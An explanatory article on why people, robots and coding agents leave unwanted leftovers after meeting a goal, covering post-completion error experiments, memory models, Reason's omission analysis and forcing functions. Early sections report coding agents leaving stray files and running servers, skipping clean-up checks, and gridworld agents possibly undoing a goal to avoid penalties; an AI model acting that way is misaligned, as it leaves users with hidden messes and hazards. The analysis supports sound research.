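# Why goal-directed agents leave the world untidy after achieving their stated objective

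## What does it mean to finish a task and leave a mess?

People, robots and computer programs that work towards a goal often reach it and leave behind changes that nobody wanted. The standard example in psychology is someone who photocopies a document and walks off with the copies, leaving the original under the lid. Psychologists call this a post-completion error, which means forgetting a familiar final step that comes after the main goal. It happens often enough that a US patent, *Method and Apparatus for Preventing Persons from Leaving Original Documents* (2008), covers a copier that scans each document for certain key words and, if it finds any, withholds the copies until the user removes the original.

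Coding agents are a second example. A coding agent is a program in which a language model reads files, edits them and runs commands until it judges a task complete. An agent asked to fix a bug may fix it but leave test scripts in the project folder and a web server running. *Prompting best practices*, Anthropic's guide for developers, says the latest Claude models sometimes write extra files as a temporary scratchpad, and it includes a sentence developers can add to their instructions to have the model delete those files at the end. Leftover servers are more of a nuisance. In *FastAPI run from agent mode left open*, a thread on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, one user reported over a dozen invisible copies of a website running in the background. The site's styling kept updating while the old server code kept running, and the user lost an hour or two to the confusion.

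Coding agents generally keep working after they have fixed the bug. *Termination Lag* (2026) compared the point at which agents first produce a correct patch with the point at which they stop. In its core settings, a median of 35 to 60% of the steps in each successful run came after the first correct patch, and the agents spent most of those steps on verification and exploration. An explanation of the mess therefore has to account for why so little of this later work goes into tidying.

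### Tea on the table

Suppose someone tells a household robot to put a cup of tea on the table. It makes the tea and puts it there, but it also leaves a cupboard open, the stove on, the milk on the counter and a vase in pieces on the floor.

| Fact about the kitchen | Before | After | In the instruction? | Can the robot still put it right? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup of tea on the table | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing to put right |
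| Cupboard | Closed | Open | No | Yes, easily, at any time |
| Stove | Off | On | No | Yes, but it is a danger until then |
| Milk | In the fridge | On the counter | No | Yes, until it spoils |
| Vase | Whole | Broken | No | No |

The *goal state* describes what must be true for the task to count as done. Here it covers only the cup, the tea and the table, not the rest of the kitchen. Each of the four other items listed in the table has two possible conditions, so there are 2⁴ = 16 different kitchens with a cup of tea on the table. All 16 satisfy the goal state equally well, but the user had one of them in mind. Each further yes-or-no fact, such as whether the fridge door is open, doubles the number.

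A *side effect* is any effect of the agent's actions that is not part of the goal. The kitchen is full of side effects, most of them harmless, such as less tea in the tin and a slightly warmer room. A *leftover* is a side effect that remains after the task, that the user would have wanted undone, and that the agent could have put right. The cupboard, the stove and the milk are leftovers. The vase is a side effect but not a leftover, because the robot can't mend it and could only have prevented the damage by walking around it. The milk starts as a leftover but becomes a loss if it stands out long enough.

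The harm a leftover does depends little on how much work it would have taken to remove. Turning off a stove takes a second, but leaving it on can start a fire. *A Real-Time Eye Tracking System for Predicting and Preventing Postcompletion Errors* (Ratwani and Trafton, 2011) cites a railway accident of January 2005 in which a crew finished its work and forgot to return a track switch to its normal position. A freight train carrying chlorine ran onto the wrong track and hit a standing train, and nine people died.

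The action that would have removed the leftover is a *restoration step*, which returns something the agent changed to the condition people expect. This condition may differ from the one it started in. The cup began the morning in the cupboard, but a robot that washed it and put it back would have ruined the task by returning the kitchen to its original state. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small simulated worlds for testing learning agents, raises this concern about agents that lose reward for changing their surroundings, since they may achieve the goal and then reverse it.

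An *achievement goal* is to make something true once, such as tea being on the table. A *maintenance goal* is to keep something true throughout, such as the vase being whole. The user wants the cupboard door to be shut again at the end, which doesn't fit either description well. If the cups are in the cupboard, the robot has to open the door to make tea, so a maintenance goal of keeping it shut would forbid the task.

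*The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) formally distinguishes keeping a condition true throughout a task from restoring it by the end. The paper treats a task as a sequence of actions that takes the world from a starting state W₀ to a final state Wₙ. The constraint "dont-disturb" requires any protected condition that holds in W₀ to hold after every action. The constraint "restore" requires the condition to hold again only in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires the opposite. It covers hanging up phones, closing drawers and returning utensils to their place. Neither constraint requires the agent to clean up after anyone else, because both are defined relative to W₀, the state of the world when the command arrived. Weld and Etzioni's example of an agent without such constraints is a road robot that fills a pothole but leaves its steamroller, some lumps of tar and an oil slick in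 the middle of a busy highway.

### Finishing is not the same as restoring

A carpenter who has hung a new front door should lock it before leaving, and a visitor who opened a garden gate on the way in should close it on the way out. Both actions are easy to miss because they come last, when the interesting part of the job is over. Locking the door finishes the task, since a door that anyone can push open is not yet doing what the customer paid for. Closing the gate restores it to how the visitor found it. A simple way to tell the two kinds of action apart is to ask whether the thing was already in the right condition before the agent began, as the closed gate was and the new door, which had never been locked, was not.

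The literature often groups restoration steps with finishing steps. Ratwani and Trafton give everyday examples of steps that people forget, including replacing a car's fuel cap, retrieving the original from the copier and attaching the file to an e-mail. The first two are restoration steps. Attaching the file is a finishing step, and if the point of the message was to send the file, omitting it means the main goal has failed. Grouping the steps is reasonable in research on memory, where position in the sequence may be what matters, but it causes problems when the question is why the world ends up untidy.

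The same mixture appears in tests of AI agents. *InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 repair jobs on computer infrastructure. The agents passed 91.5% of the checks on whether the system worked again but only 38.9% of the checks on clean-up. The lower figure is good evidence that agents miss the last obligations of a job, but much weaker evidence that they fail to undo their own changes, because the clean-up checks all come from two tasks and include steps that belong to the repair itself. In one task, agents repaired a data-sharing service but left a marker recording that the incident was still open, and they passed one clean-up check out of 54. The marker belonged to the incident they had come to deal with, so closing it was part of finishing the job. In the other task, the checks cover packaging residue and also scheduler limits that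 had drifted from their proper values, and correcting those limits was part of the repair.

The distinction between an unfinished task and a mess also affects who notices the problem. Someone who receives an e-mail without its attachment will soon reply to say so, but someone checking whether a cup of tea was made properly wouldn't think to check whether the cupboard was left open.

### Why nobody mentions the cupboard

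Users who want the cupboard closed mostly don't say so, because it seems too obvious to mention. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, argue that people's requests depend on shared context and on constraints that the speaker expects the listener to work out. They built 205 simulated scenarios in which a simple request had unstated requirements that an agent could discover by exploring its surroundings. The best of 16 models passed 48.3% of them. The requirements covered privacy, accessibility and catastrophic risk, so the figure doesn't measure tidiness specifically, but it does show how much a short request can leave the listener to work out.

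Real requests are incomplete in a similar way. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (2026) examined a sample of recorded coding sessions and found that 56% of opening instructions were incomplete, meaning that important requirements appeared only later in the conversation. The missing requirements concerned the scope of the task and how to carry out, check and deliver the work. This count would leave out restoration steps that no one ever mentioned, because it includes only requirements that users noticed were missing and added later.

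Even a thorough user would never finish listing the things an agent should leave undisturbed. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) give the example of a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and has a vase of water in its path. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the robot could also damage many other things, such as electrical sockets and the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify them all. They point out that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference about the rest. They also note that this resembles the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI over how to describe an action's effects without also listing everything it leaves unchanged.

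Economists and lawyers encountered this problem long before roboticists did. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) draws on research into why contracts never cover everything. The parties can't foresee every circumstance, and working out and writing down terms for all those they can foresee isn't worth the effort. Contracts between people work anyway. A person hired to carry boxes under a contract that doesn't mention vases will still walk around a vase, because she reads into the agreement an implied term about not breaking things. Courts, custom, reputation and her own sense of guilt all help enforce that term. A robot given the same contract has only the written terms, without the implied one or anything to enforce it.

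That contrast was sharper in 2018 than it is now. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about kitchens and can state that a stove should be off when nobody is cooking. It may lack information about this kitchen and this user, and Anthropic advises developers to think of Claude as a brilliant new employee who does not know the norms of the workplace. Tests are needed to show whether a model that can state the general rule will apply it unprompted.

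### Three causes of the same mess

An agent might leave a stove on for at least three reasons. The stove looks the same in each case, but each reason has its own test.

**The goal does not include the cleanup step.** The test is whether the task would still count as done, under the agent's goal, with the leftover in place. If the robot's whole objective is tea on the table, a lit stove is not a failure by that measure. Better sensors would not help, because detecting a change is different from recognising it as unwanted. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) makes this distinction with a robot that may detect the scratch it has made on a wall without recognising that anybody minds. Planning theory deals with this cause of mess. A planner that looks for the route to its goal that takes the least effort can be shown to omit any restoration step that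 takes effort and that the goal does not require. Practitioners usually give the same diagnosis. *Cleanup & Hygiene*, a guide to working with coding agents, attributes leftover files and debugging code to agents optimising for the explicit task, though it offers no measurements.

**The step is known but dropped.** The test is whether the agent already had the step on its list before anyone pointed out the leftover. The person at the photocopier is an example. Byrne and Bovair (1997), in *A Working-Memory Model of a Common Procedural Error*, connect such errors with procedures that have an extra step after the main goal, and later experiments have added much of the detail. *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b*, which concerns safety checklists, makes a similar distinction between slips and omissions, which come from lapses of attention or memory, and mistakes, which come from inexperience,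 poor training or bad judgment. The timing in the test matters most for language models. A model asked afterwards whether it should have stopped the server will probably agree, but that may show only that it can work out the answer once someone has raised the question.

**The step takes more effort than the reward justifies.** This explanation applies if the agent would take the step were it easier or better rewarded. A driver who leaves a shopping trolley in the middle of a car park in heavy rain knows where it belongs but doesn't think returning it is worth getting wet. Sometimes skipping the step is the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine that the boxes contain medical equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody would want the carrier to take the long way round a vase.

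The first and third causes overlap. An agent gains nothing from a step its goal omits, so any effort the step takes is reason enough to skip it, and every case of the first cause could be described as a case of the third. It is more useful to reserve the third for agents whose goal gives tidiness some weight, but too little. The two causes then need different remedies. Adding "and turn off the stove" to the instruction addresses the first cause and may also help with the second by serving as a reminder, but an agent that had already weighed the stove against the effort needs a goal that weighs them differently.

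Some leftovers have nothing to do with the agent's goal, memory or incentives. In *Cursor occupying ports and not freeing up when the terminal window is killed*, another thread on the Cursor forum, a user closed the terminal in which the agent had started a web server, but the server kept running. A reply described this as a known issue in which the product ended the terminal process but not the processes it had spawned. The user took the restoration step and it failed, so the fix has to be made in the tools. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one such fix, a command that ends a background task together with all its child processes. An investigator who finds a stray server should rule out this kind of failure before concluding anything about what the agent wanted or forgot.

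## Why do people forget the last step once the main goal is met?

Someone who leaves the original in the photocopier nearly always knows that it has to come out, has taken it out many times before and will probably take it out next time. Psychologists therefore class this post-completion error as a slip rather than a mistake. *The Effect of Interruptions on Postcompletion and Other Procedural Errors* (Li, Blandford and colleagues, 2008) describes these errors as infrequent but persistent, because people usually remember the step but continue to miss it occasionally.

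To study why people forget a last step, experimenters must first rule out the possibility that they never learned it. Li and colleagues trained 35 students on a computer game, using software that made them correct each error before continuing. The researchers discarded the data from two students who then missed the last step on every trial, since they may never have learned it. Of the 31 people whose data they analysed, 20 missed the step at least once and remembered it at other times, even though the software beeped whenever they made an error. Li, Blandford and colleagues (2005) found in *Post-completion errors in problem solving* that people also make this error while solving problems, so it does not require a well-practised routine.

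Slips in familiar tasks are hard to study because they are rare. *Brief Lags in Interrupted Sequential Performance* (Altmann and Trafton, 2015) cites an experiment on making coffee in which error rates reached only 4%, even when interruptions came at the worst moments. Researchers therefore design tasks that provoke slips, for instance by loading people's memory or removing on-screen cues to their progress. The percentages in this research come from such tasks, so they show what makes forgetting more likely but are a poor guide to how often people leave originals in photocopiers.

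### The Phaser game

Much of the research relies on a game that Byrne and Bovair used in their 1997 study. The player destroys enemy ships with a weapon called the Phaser. Firing it takes a fixed procedure, which includes switching on a component called the Tracker. The player repeats the firing steps until the ship is gone and then has to switch the Tracker off, which is a restoration step. Leaving it on is the post-completion error.

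With nothing else to remember, players left the Tracker on at 13 of 140 opportunities, or 9.3%. Byrne and Bovair then tested players with and without a memory load, which required them to keep track of a running series of letters and recall them. They also measured each player's working memory, the small store that holds whatever a person is using at the moment, and divided the players into high-capacity and low-capacity groups. Li and colleagues report that high-capacity players without the letters made the error about 15% of the time, while low-capacity players with the letters made it about 75% of the time. The error rates of high-capacity players with the letters and low-capacity players without them did not differ reliably.

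Byrne and Bovair explained this with a computer simulation in which every item in memory has an *activation*, a number for how easily the person can recall it. *Memory Processes of Sequential Action Selection* (Tamborello, Trafton and Altmann, 2015) summarises how the simulation works. For the Tracker, the sequence is as follows.

1. The player's knowledge of the procedure forms a tree. The main goal, destroying the ship, is at the top, with subgoals below it and single steps at the bottom.
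2. While the ship is still there, the main goal passes activation down to the subgoals, and they pass it on to the steps. A subgoal remains available only as long as its activation stays above a threshold.
3. The player destroys the ship. The main goal is now satisfied and stops supplying activation, although one subgoal, switching off the Tracker, is still outstanding.
4. That subgoal has to last on what activation it can keep. A player with memory to spare can usually keep it above the threshold long enough to act on it.
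5. A player who is also holding letters in mind has less to spare, because the letters draw on the same limited supply. The subgoal drops below the threshold, and the player moves on to the next ship with the Tracker still running.

The simulation explains why people rarely forget a step in the middle of a task, when the unmet goal still keeps the steps under it active in memory. It also explains the pattern across the groups, since a small memory and a heavy load both leave too little capacity to hold every step.

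Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, point out a problem with the fixed supply. In the simulation, activation moves between items but its total never changes, so an item that the player no longer needs loses activation only if another item gains it. When there is little else to remember, the satisfied goal of destroying the ship keeps its activation and interferes with the remaining step. Errors should then become more common as the load gets lighter, but Byrne and Bovair's players showed the opposite pattern. Altmann and Trafton accept the central idea that the main goal supports the steps that depend on it, but they conclude that items must also fade by themselves.

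### Fading and reminders

In Altmann and Trafton's own model, a person acts on whichever goal is most active at the moment. Old goals linger and form a kind of mental clutter, so a new goal has to be more active than the clutter if it is to guide what the person does. They give the activation of a goal as

m = ln(n / √T)

where n is the number of times the person has brought the goal to mind and T is the time in seconds since they formed it. Random noise is added to this value at every moment, which is why a person can remember a step on Monday and forget it under identical conditions on Tuesday.

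If someone spends a second and a half fixing a goal in mind, recalling it every tenth of a second, and then turns to something else, the goal's activation starts at ln(15/√1.5), or about 2.5. It falls to 1.3 after 15 seconds, 0.8 after 45 seconds and 0.5 after 75 seconds. About three-fifths of that loss happens in the first 15 seconds.

Once a goal has sunk below newer ones in memory, only a reminder can bring it back. The reminder can be an object in view or another thought, but the person must have linked it with the goal beforehand. In a practised routine, each step reminds the person of the next. Altmann and Trafton conclude that people should forget the last step by default, since the goal that supported it has gone, and that a theory therefore needs to explain how people usually remember it. They propose that, with repetition, the second-to-last step comes to serve as a reminder of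 the last.

Unlike a theory based only on memory load, this account predicts that an interruption should be most likely to make someone forget the last step if it falls between the reminder and that step. If it falls earlier, the person resumes the task, reaches the second-last step and gets the reminder as usual.

### Interrupting people who make doughnuts

Li and colleagues tested the prediction with a simulated doughnut machine. The player enters quantities in five compartments in a fixed order, presses a button to process the doughnuts, then reads and dismisses a report of how many were made. The last step is to clean the machine by pressing the same button again. The player then fetches the next order from a second computer, placed at right angles to the first so that the player has to turn away from the machine. At chosen moments, the software replaced the machine with an unrelated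 arithmetic task about packing doughnuts.

*Further investigations into post-completion error* (Li, Cox and colleagues, 2006) and the 2008 paper each reported two experiments. The first experiment is the same in both, so there are three in all. The table gives the average rate at which players forgot to clean the machine.

| Experiment | Interruption just before cleaning | Interruption earlier in the task | No interruption |
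|---|---|---|---|
| 75-second interruptions, 31 people | 29.8% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| 45-second interruptions, 11 people | 52.2% | 27.3% | 18.2% |
| 15-second interruptions, 10 people | 40.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 75-second interruptions, cleaning needed on only a third of orders, 34 people | 41.2% | 17.6% | 23.5% |

The 45-second and 15-second groups belong to the same experiment. The position of the interruption mattered every time. In the first experiment, an interruption just before cleaning more than tripled the error rate, while an earlier one made no detectable difference, as Altmann and Trafton's model implies. The second column is somewhat hard to explain if interruptions simply tire or distract people.

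The results on duration are much weaker. Li and colleagues expected that 15 seconds might be too short for the goal to fade, which would remove the effect of position. The effect remained, and the difference between the 15-second and 45-second groups was not statistically reliable. They note that the error rate roughly tripled with 75-second interruptions and only doubled with the shorter ones, but this compares different people in different experiments. The 15-second group forgot to clean more often than the 75-second group in every column. The 15-second and 45-second groups had 10 and 11 people, so the experiment could have missed a real effect of duration. The formula also gives a reason to expect a small effect, because a goal fades less between 15 and 45 seconds than in the first 15.

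These results are also hard to read as evidence about fading because a player who returns from an interruption just before cleaning sees a screen that looks like a finished job, with a signal to collect the next order. Li and colleagues call this a *false completion signal*. Someone at a photocopier gets a similar signal from having the copies in hand. In the first experiment, every player who forgot to clean went directly to the other computer. Errors after interruptions elsewhere in the task were less uniform. In 14 of 31 cases the player repeated the step before the interruption, and the rest followed no consistent pattern. So the screen was probably steering people towards the next order while their memory of cleaning was fading, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

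In the last experiment in the table, a message at the start of some orders told players that the machine had gunk in it and would need cleaning afterwards. Players forgot to clean it on about 27% of these orders. They also cleaned a machine that didn't need it 45 times in 408 opportunities. Li and colleagues wanted to make cleaning less practised than the other steps, but they concede that they also turned it into a test of *prospective memory*, which is remembering to do something later. Forgetting a last step is closely related to failures of prospective memory. *A memory for goals model of prospective memory* (Trafton and Harrison, 2023) has since extended Altmann and Trafton's model to show how something a person sees can bring an intention back to mind.

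### Praise and criticism

In *Task Structure and Postcompletion Error in the Execution of a Routine Procedure* (2006), Byrne and Davis used the Phaser game again to test whether people forget the last step because they don't care enough about it. According to Li and colleagues, some players received praise for good performance, some received reports of their poor performance, and some repeated the training. Errors became less common in every condition over the sessions, but none of these measures reduced them reliably more than practice alone.

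This is evidence against the idea that players skipped the last step because they judged it not worth the effort. That explanation was never very likely here, since the step takes one click. It better explains the shopping trolley left out in the rain.

Byrne and Davis also changed the game for some players so that they had to switch off the Tracker before the task was complete. These players stopped making the error altogether. The result fits Byrne and Bovair's simulation, because the main goal is still unmet when the step is due and can still support it. But a step required to finish the task may also be impossible to skip, which would itself prevent the error.

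### One simulation for several slips

If the last step is easy to forget because of ordinary features of memory, a simulation of ordinary memory should produce post-completion errors without a special mechanism for them. Tamborello and colleagues built such a simulation and tested it on a task called UNRAVEL, which has no final step. Each letter of the word stands for one of seven simple choices, such as whether a character is underlined or in italics (U) and whether a letter is near the start of the alphabet (N). People work through the seven in order and then start again, and nothing on the screen shows which comes next. A typing task occasionally interrupts them, and they have to resume where they left off.

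People make two kinds of sequence error: they skip steps and they repeat them. In the simulation, skips happen because each step is a strong reminder of the next one and a weaker reminder of those after it, and random noise occasionally makes the reminder of a later step the stronger one. After an interruption, the simulated person has only partly recovered their place in the sequence, so the reminder of the correct step is weaker and noise causes more errors. Repeated steps have a different cause in the simulation. During the interruption, the person rehearses the last thing they did, and if they begin by retrieving a memory from one or two steps back, each rehearsal strengthens the wrong memory.

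Tamborello and colleagues compared 1,000 simulated people with 300 real students, and the simulated averages accounted for 87% of the variation in the human averages. A later paper, *Human Error as an Emergent Property of Action Selection and Task Place-Holding*, reports that the model reproduces the 30% effect of interruptions on post-completion errors in a stock-trading task and the 45% interaction between memory capacity and memory load in the Phaser game. The model also reproduces the much smaller effects of interruption in the UNRAVEL task, 5% for repeated steps and 3% for skipped ones.

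Tamborello and colleagues conclude that a post-completion error is the same as any other skipped step, except that the step is functionally isolated from the rest of its task. The breadth of the match is a good argument for this. But they acknowledge that a successful simulation shows only that a mechanism can produce the errors, and a different one might too. Altmann and Trafton's 2015 model is already a rival for UNRAVEL. In their model, a person works out every step afresh by remembering which step they have just done and then looking up the next one. In the simulation by Tamborello and colleagues, people do this only after an interruption and otherwise keep their place in working memory. The two papers share two authors, but their models differ on what happens between one routine step and the next.

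### Is there anything special about the last step?

Li and colleagues also looked at errors elsewhere in the doughnut task. In 2006 they found that players made errors 25% of the time when a step came straight after an interruption, and only about 2% of the time otherwise. They concluded from this that interruptions affect post-completion errors in the same way as other errors.

The 2008 analysis of the same 31 people separated *sequence errors*, in which the player goes to the wrong compartment, from *initialisation errors*, in which the player goes to the right compartment but forgets to press the selector that activates it. Interruptions had a large effect on sequence errors, which occurred 22.6% of the time straight after an interruption and 0.6% of the time without one. They had no such effect on initialisation errors (3.2% and 4.0%). So interruptions can cause errors in the middle of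 a sequence as well as at the end. Pressing the selector seems to depend less on a reminder from the previous step, and Li and colleagues suggest that players may have to recall deliberately that the machine needs it.

They still regard post-completion errors as distinct from sequence errors, and the figures for uninterrupted orders support this distinction. In the first experiment, where players had to clean the machine after every order, they forgot to do so on 8.6% of uninterrupted orders, while their sequence error rate was only 0.6%. In the experiment where a third of the orders required cleaning, the rates were 23.5% and 0.9%. Li and colleagues attribute that second gap to lack of practice, which leaves a weaker link between cleaning and the step before it. But lack of practice can't explain the gap in the first experiment, so something else about the last step made it easier to miss.

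Coming last may not fully explain why people forget a step, either. Players in the first experiment most often missed a step at the beginning, pressing the selector for the first compartment. They forgot it on about a third of all trials, twice the 16% on which they forgot to clean. Li and colleagues had not expected this and could only speculate that the start of a task demands more of memory.

Pressing a selector and cleaning the doughnut machine are both steps that the machine requires but that don't contribute directly to making doughnuts. In *Different Cognitive Mechanisms Account for Different Types of Procedural Steps*, Ament, Blandford and Cox (2009) call such steps *device-specific*, and steps that do contribute directly to the person's goal *task-specific*. They proposed that people hold device-specific steps less firmly in memory wherever they occur, and that the post-completion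 error is one example of this.

They tested the idea with a game about flying a plane to deliver a secret message. It had 28 steps, of which 11 were device-specific. Five of those were clean-up steps that came after a task or part of a task, such as switching off the radio, four came before one, and two stood on their own, such as releasing the brakes. In the first experiment, 11 players got 5.3% of device-specific steps wrong and 1.8% of task-specific ones. In the second, 12 players got 6.3% and 1.1% wrong. Among the device-specific steps, the clean-up steps had the lowest error rate in the first experiment (4.3%) and the highest in the second (7.6%). That reversal probably means only that the study had too few players to rank the three kinds of step. The results give no sign that clean-up steps are distinctly more error-prone than other device-specific steps.

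Ament and colleagues suspected that the difference arose because people rely on what they see to remember device-specific steps, so in the second experiment they hid some of the buttons. Players made more errors when a button was hidden, but the increase was no greater for device-specific steps than for others. *The role of goal relevance in the occurrence of systematic slip errors* (Ament, 2011), a later doctoral thesis, reports six experiments. People made more errors on device-oriented steps (the thesis's term), took longer over them, and left out a greater proportion of them. A memory load also impaired performance more on these steps. Ament concluded that a step's relevance to the goal plays an important part in whether people get it wrong.

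This account fits some everyday cases poorly. For example, people often forget to attach a file to an e-mail, even though attaching it is essential to the goal.

Halbrügge, Quade and Engelbrecht (2016), in *Cognitive Strategies in HCI and Their Implications on User Error*, make a different objection, that a step can be irrelevant to the goal and still be impossible to leave out. For example, a cash machine may hold back the money until the customer takes the card. Citing their own earlier research, they claim that whether a step is obligatory matters much more than whether it serves only the device. In their new study, 24 people used a kitchen assistant, a program that suggests recipes and keeps shopping lists, without artificial interruptions or extra memory tasks. The participants made 85 omissions in 6,921 clicks, a rate of 1.2%. Device-oriented steps had more errors and obligatory steps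 had fewer, but the errors were concentrated in steps that were both device-oriented and optional, such as ticking off ingredients the user had already selected.

Halbrügge and colleagues argue that fading memories can't easily explain why people omit obligatory steps less often than non-obligatory ones. They propose that people who forget a step look around the screen for something to do next, and what they find may remind them of it. In their model, the overall goal still supports steps, but only those that serve it, so a device-oriented step lacks that support from the start. In Byrne and Bovair's model, the last step has the same support as the others until the goal is met.

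These two versions should make different predictions about a step that serves only the device but falls in the middle of the task, while the goal is still unmet. The forgotten selectors and brakes support Halbrügge and colleagues' version. Players stopped forgetting the Tracker once it came before the end, which supports Byrne and Bovair's version, unless the new design simply left them no way to skip it. The doughnut machine doesn't help decide between the two, because cleaning it comes last, makes no doughnuts and is easy to skip. Most restoration steps, such as taking the original out of the photocopier, have the same three features.

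## Which forgotten steps can be predicted, and what stops people forgetting them?

The psychologist James Reason argued that people can prevent omissions without settling the dispute about memory. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason (2008) divides an action into four stages: forming a plan, storing the intention, carrying out the action and checking progress. A step can be missed at any stage. Someone may never plan to turn off the stove, may plan to but forget, may lose their place in the routine, or may check the kitchen and not notice the flame. Afterwards, even the person who made the error finds it hard to tell which stage failed. Reason therefore suggested examining the task instead of the mind, since some steps are easy to omit whoever is doing the job.

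Reason developed the method for aircraft maintenance, in a 1997 workshop paper printed in Shepherd's *Human Error In Aviation Maintenance*. Maintenance is a good place to study restoration steps because engineers have to put back what they take apart. He reports that far more errors occur during reassembly than disassembly, and that omissions made up nearly 60% of the recorded maintenance lapses at one major airline. A British survey of maintenance problems found that engineers also left tools and other loose objects in the aircraft.

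### Features that make a step easy to miss

Reason's example is the photocopier. He lists four features that make people likely to leave the last page of the original behind:

- Nothing prompts the step. The person had to remove each earlier page to make room for the next one, but the last page has no successor. Reason calls such a step *functionally isolated*.
- The person already has a complete copy, which was the main goal.
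- The step comes near the end, when people start thinking about their next task.
- The page is out of sight under the lid.

His list for maintenance work is longer. It includes steps that aren't required in similar tasks, have recently changed, depend on an earlier condition, or involve fitting several items, such as washers. An analyst counts how many of these features each step of a written procedure has. Reason's team turned this method into an Error Reduction Kit, a plasticised sheet listing 20 features, each with a score for how strongly it predicts omission. A quality inspector with no training in psychology could use it.

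In *Combating omission errors through task analysis and good reminders*, Reason (2002) applied the method to health care and tested it on photocopying. According to Tim Albert's summary for the journal that published the paper, 95 people rated 15 possible omissions in photocopying. Leaving the last original behind was rated the most common, as Reason had predicted from the step's features.

The ratings measure what people believe or remember about photocopying, and nobody in this study counted pages left in copiers. Some omissions are also easier to remember, because people soon miss a page they left behind but may never learn that they left the machine set to enlarge. Psychologists already used the forgotten original as a standard example, so predicting it was not a demanding test. A better test would be to score the steps of an unfamiliar task in advance and then count which ones people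 leave out.

The photocopier example also can't show how much each feature matters, because several of them usually occur together. Most steps that follow the main goal also come near the end and have no next step to prompt them. Love, Davis and colleagues follow Reason in treating the effects as additive in *It's Not Just About Bricks and Mortar*, a study of omissions in construction. But because these three features overlap, they may all describe the same cause. The doughnut-machine experiments suggest that position, at least, is an unreliable guide, since the step players missed most often was at the beginning.

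### Scoring a cup of tea

Analysts usually lay out a procedure for this kind of scoring as a *hierarchical task analysis*. They write the overall goal at the top, divide it into subgoals, and divide those into single actions. They then add a plan that gives the order of the actions and any conditions. Here is a short analysis of a person making tea, with the restoration steps in italics.

**Goal: a cup of tea on the table**

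1. Boil water: fill the kettle, light the stove, wait.
2. Get a cup: open the cupboard, take out a cup, *close the cupboard*.
3. Brew the tea: put tea in the cup, lift the kettle and pour, *turn off the stove*.
4. Add milk: take the milk from the fridge, pour, *put the milk back*.
5. Carry the cup to the table.

**Plan:** do 1, and do 2 while the water heats. Then do 3. Do 4 only if the drinker takes milk. Finish with 5.

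The table below gives one point for each of five of Reason's features. It assumes that the person tidies along the way and puts the kettle back on the burner, where it hides a low flame. Many people tidy only after they have served the tea, which would change the scores.

| Restoration step | Nothing prompts it | After the main goal | Near the end | Out of sight | Not always needed | Score if left until last | Score if done at once |
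|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the cupboard | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 3 | 1 |
| Turn off the stove | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 | 1 |
| Put the milk back | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 | 3 |

Turning off the stove while the kettle is still in hand removes three of that step's four risk features. Putting the milk back at once helps less, because that step still comes late and is only sometimes necessary. Some of these entries are debatable. For example, an open cupboard door at head height is arguably a prompt to close it.

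The scores leave out how much an omission matters. The stove and the milk both score four points, although forgetting the stove is far more dangerous. Other methods also assess consequences. In *The application of human reliability analysis to carpal tunnel decompression*, five surgeons wrote a hierarchical task analysis of a hand operation and identified the errors that could credibly occur in each subtask. They then judged each error's consequences and gave it one of four probability levels, from under 1 in 1,000 to over 1 in 50. These probabilities came from published literature and the surgeons' agreement, so they too rest partly on opinion.

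Both methods can assess only the steps that the analyst has written down, so if nobody thinks to include the cupboard, it gets no score.

### What a reminder has to do

Once an analyst has found a step that people are likely to forget, the cheapest remedy is a reminder. Reason thinks every reminder should catch the person's attention at the critical moment, be close to the step in time and place, make clear when and where to act, say what to do, and let the person check off the separate items. In many situations, he adds, it should also work for a range of steps, block further progress until the person has acted, stay visible long enough to confirm that the step is done, and then be easy to remove.

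A note on the fridge that says "stove" fails most of these criteria. It is in the wrong place, doesn't show when to act, and looks the same whether the stove is on or off. A whistling kettle is better timed, but it prompts the person to pour the water, and it goes quiet as soon as they lift it, when the next step is to turn off the burner.

Reason also asked 147 undergraduates how they remembered necessary tasks. Albert reports that the most common answers were Post-it notes, diary entries and lists, and that ten academic psychologists then judged how well such strategies met Reason's five main requirements for reminders. This doesn't test whether reminders that meet the requirements prevent more omissions, though Reason expected well-placed reminders to make "a substantial dent" in their number.

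He regarded reminders as a temporary measure, and in the paper in Shepherd's volume he calls them "first aid" for aircraft already in service. He preferred parts that engineers can fit in only one way, systems that disable themselves when a part is missing, and inspections that require less handling.

### Leaving nothing until last

The cash machine is the best-known redesign to deal with a forgotten last step. On older machines, customers had to take their card back after receiving their cash, which was easy to forget. *A Note on Formal User Modelling in User Interface Design* describes how Paul Curzon and Ann Blandford used this example in research on checking designs mathematically for such errors.

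Many cash machines now hold back the money until the customer takes their card. This makes taking the card compulsory and puts it before the main goal. The last step is now taking the money, which few people forget because it is what they came for.

Ratwani, McCurry and Trafton, in *Predicting Postcompletion Errors using Eye Movements* (2008), describe a more thorough redesign, where the customer swipes the card without letting go of it. They call removing the forgotten step the most effective remedy. The experimental support comes from Byrne and Davis's redesign of the Phaser game, which was tested in a laboratory and doesn't show how many lost cards banks have prevented.

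A *forcing function* is a design that blocks the next action until the user has completed an earlier one. The copier in the patent, which withholds copies until the user removes the original, is another example. Restoration steps are hard to enforce this way because there is often nothing left to withhold. Once the tea is on the table, the tea-maker wants nothing more from the kitchen. The designer has to move the step earlier, as with the bank card, or find a later action that depends on it.

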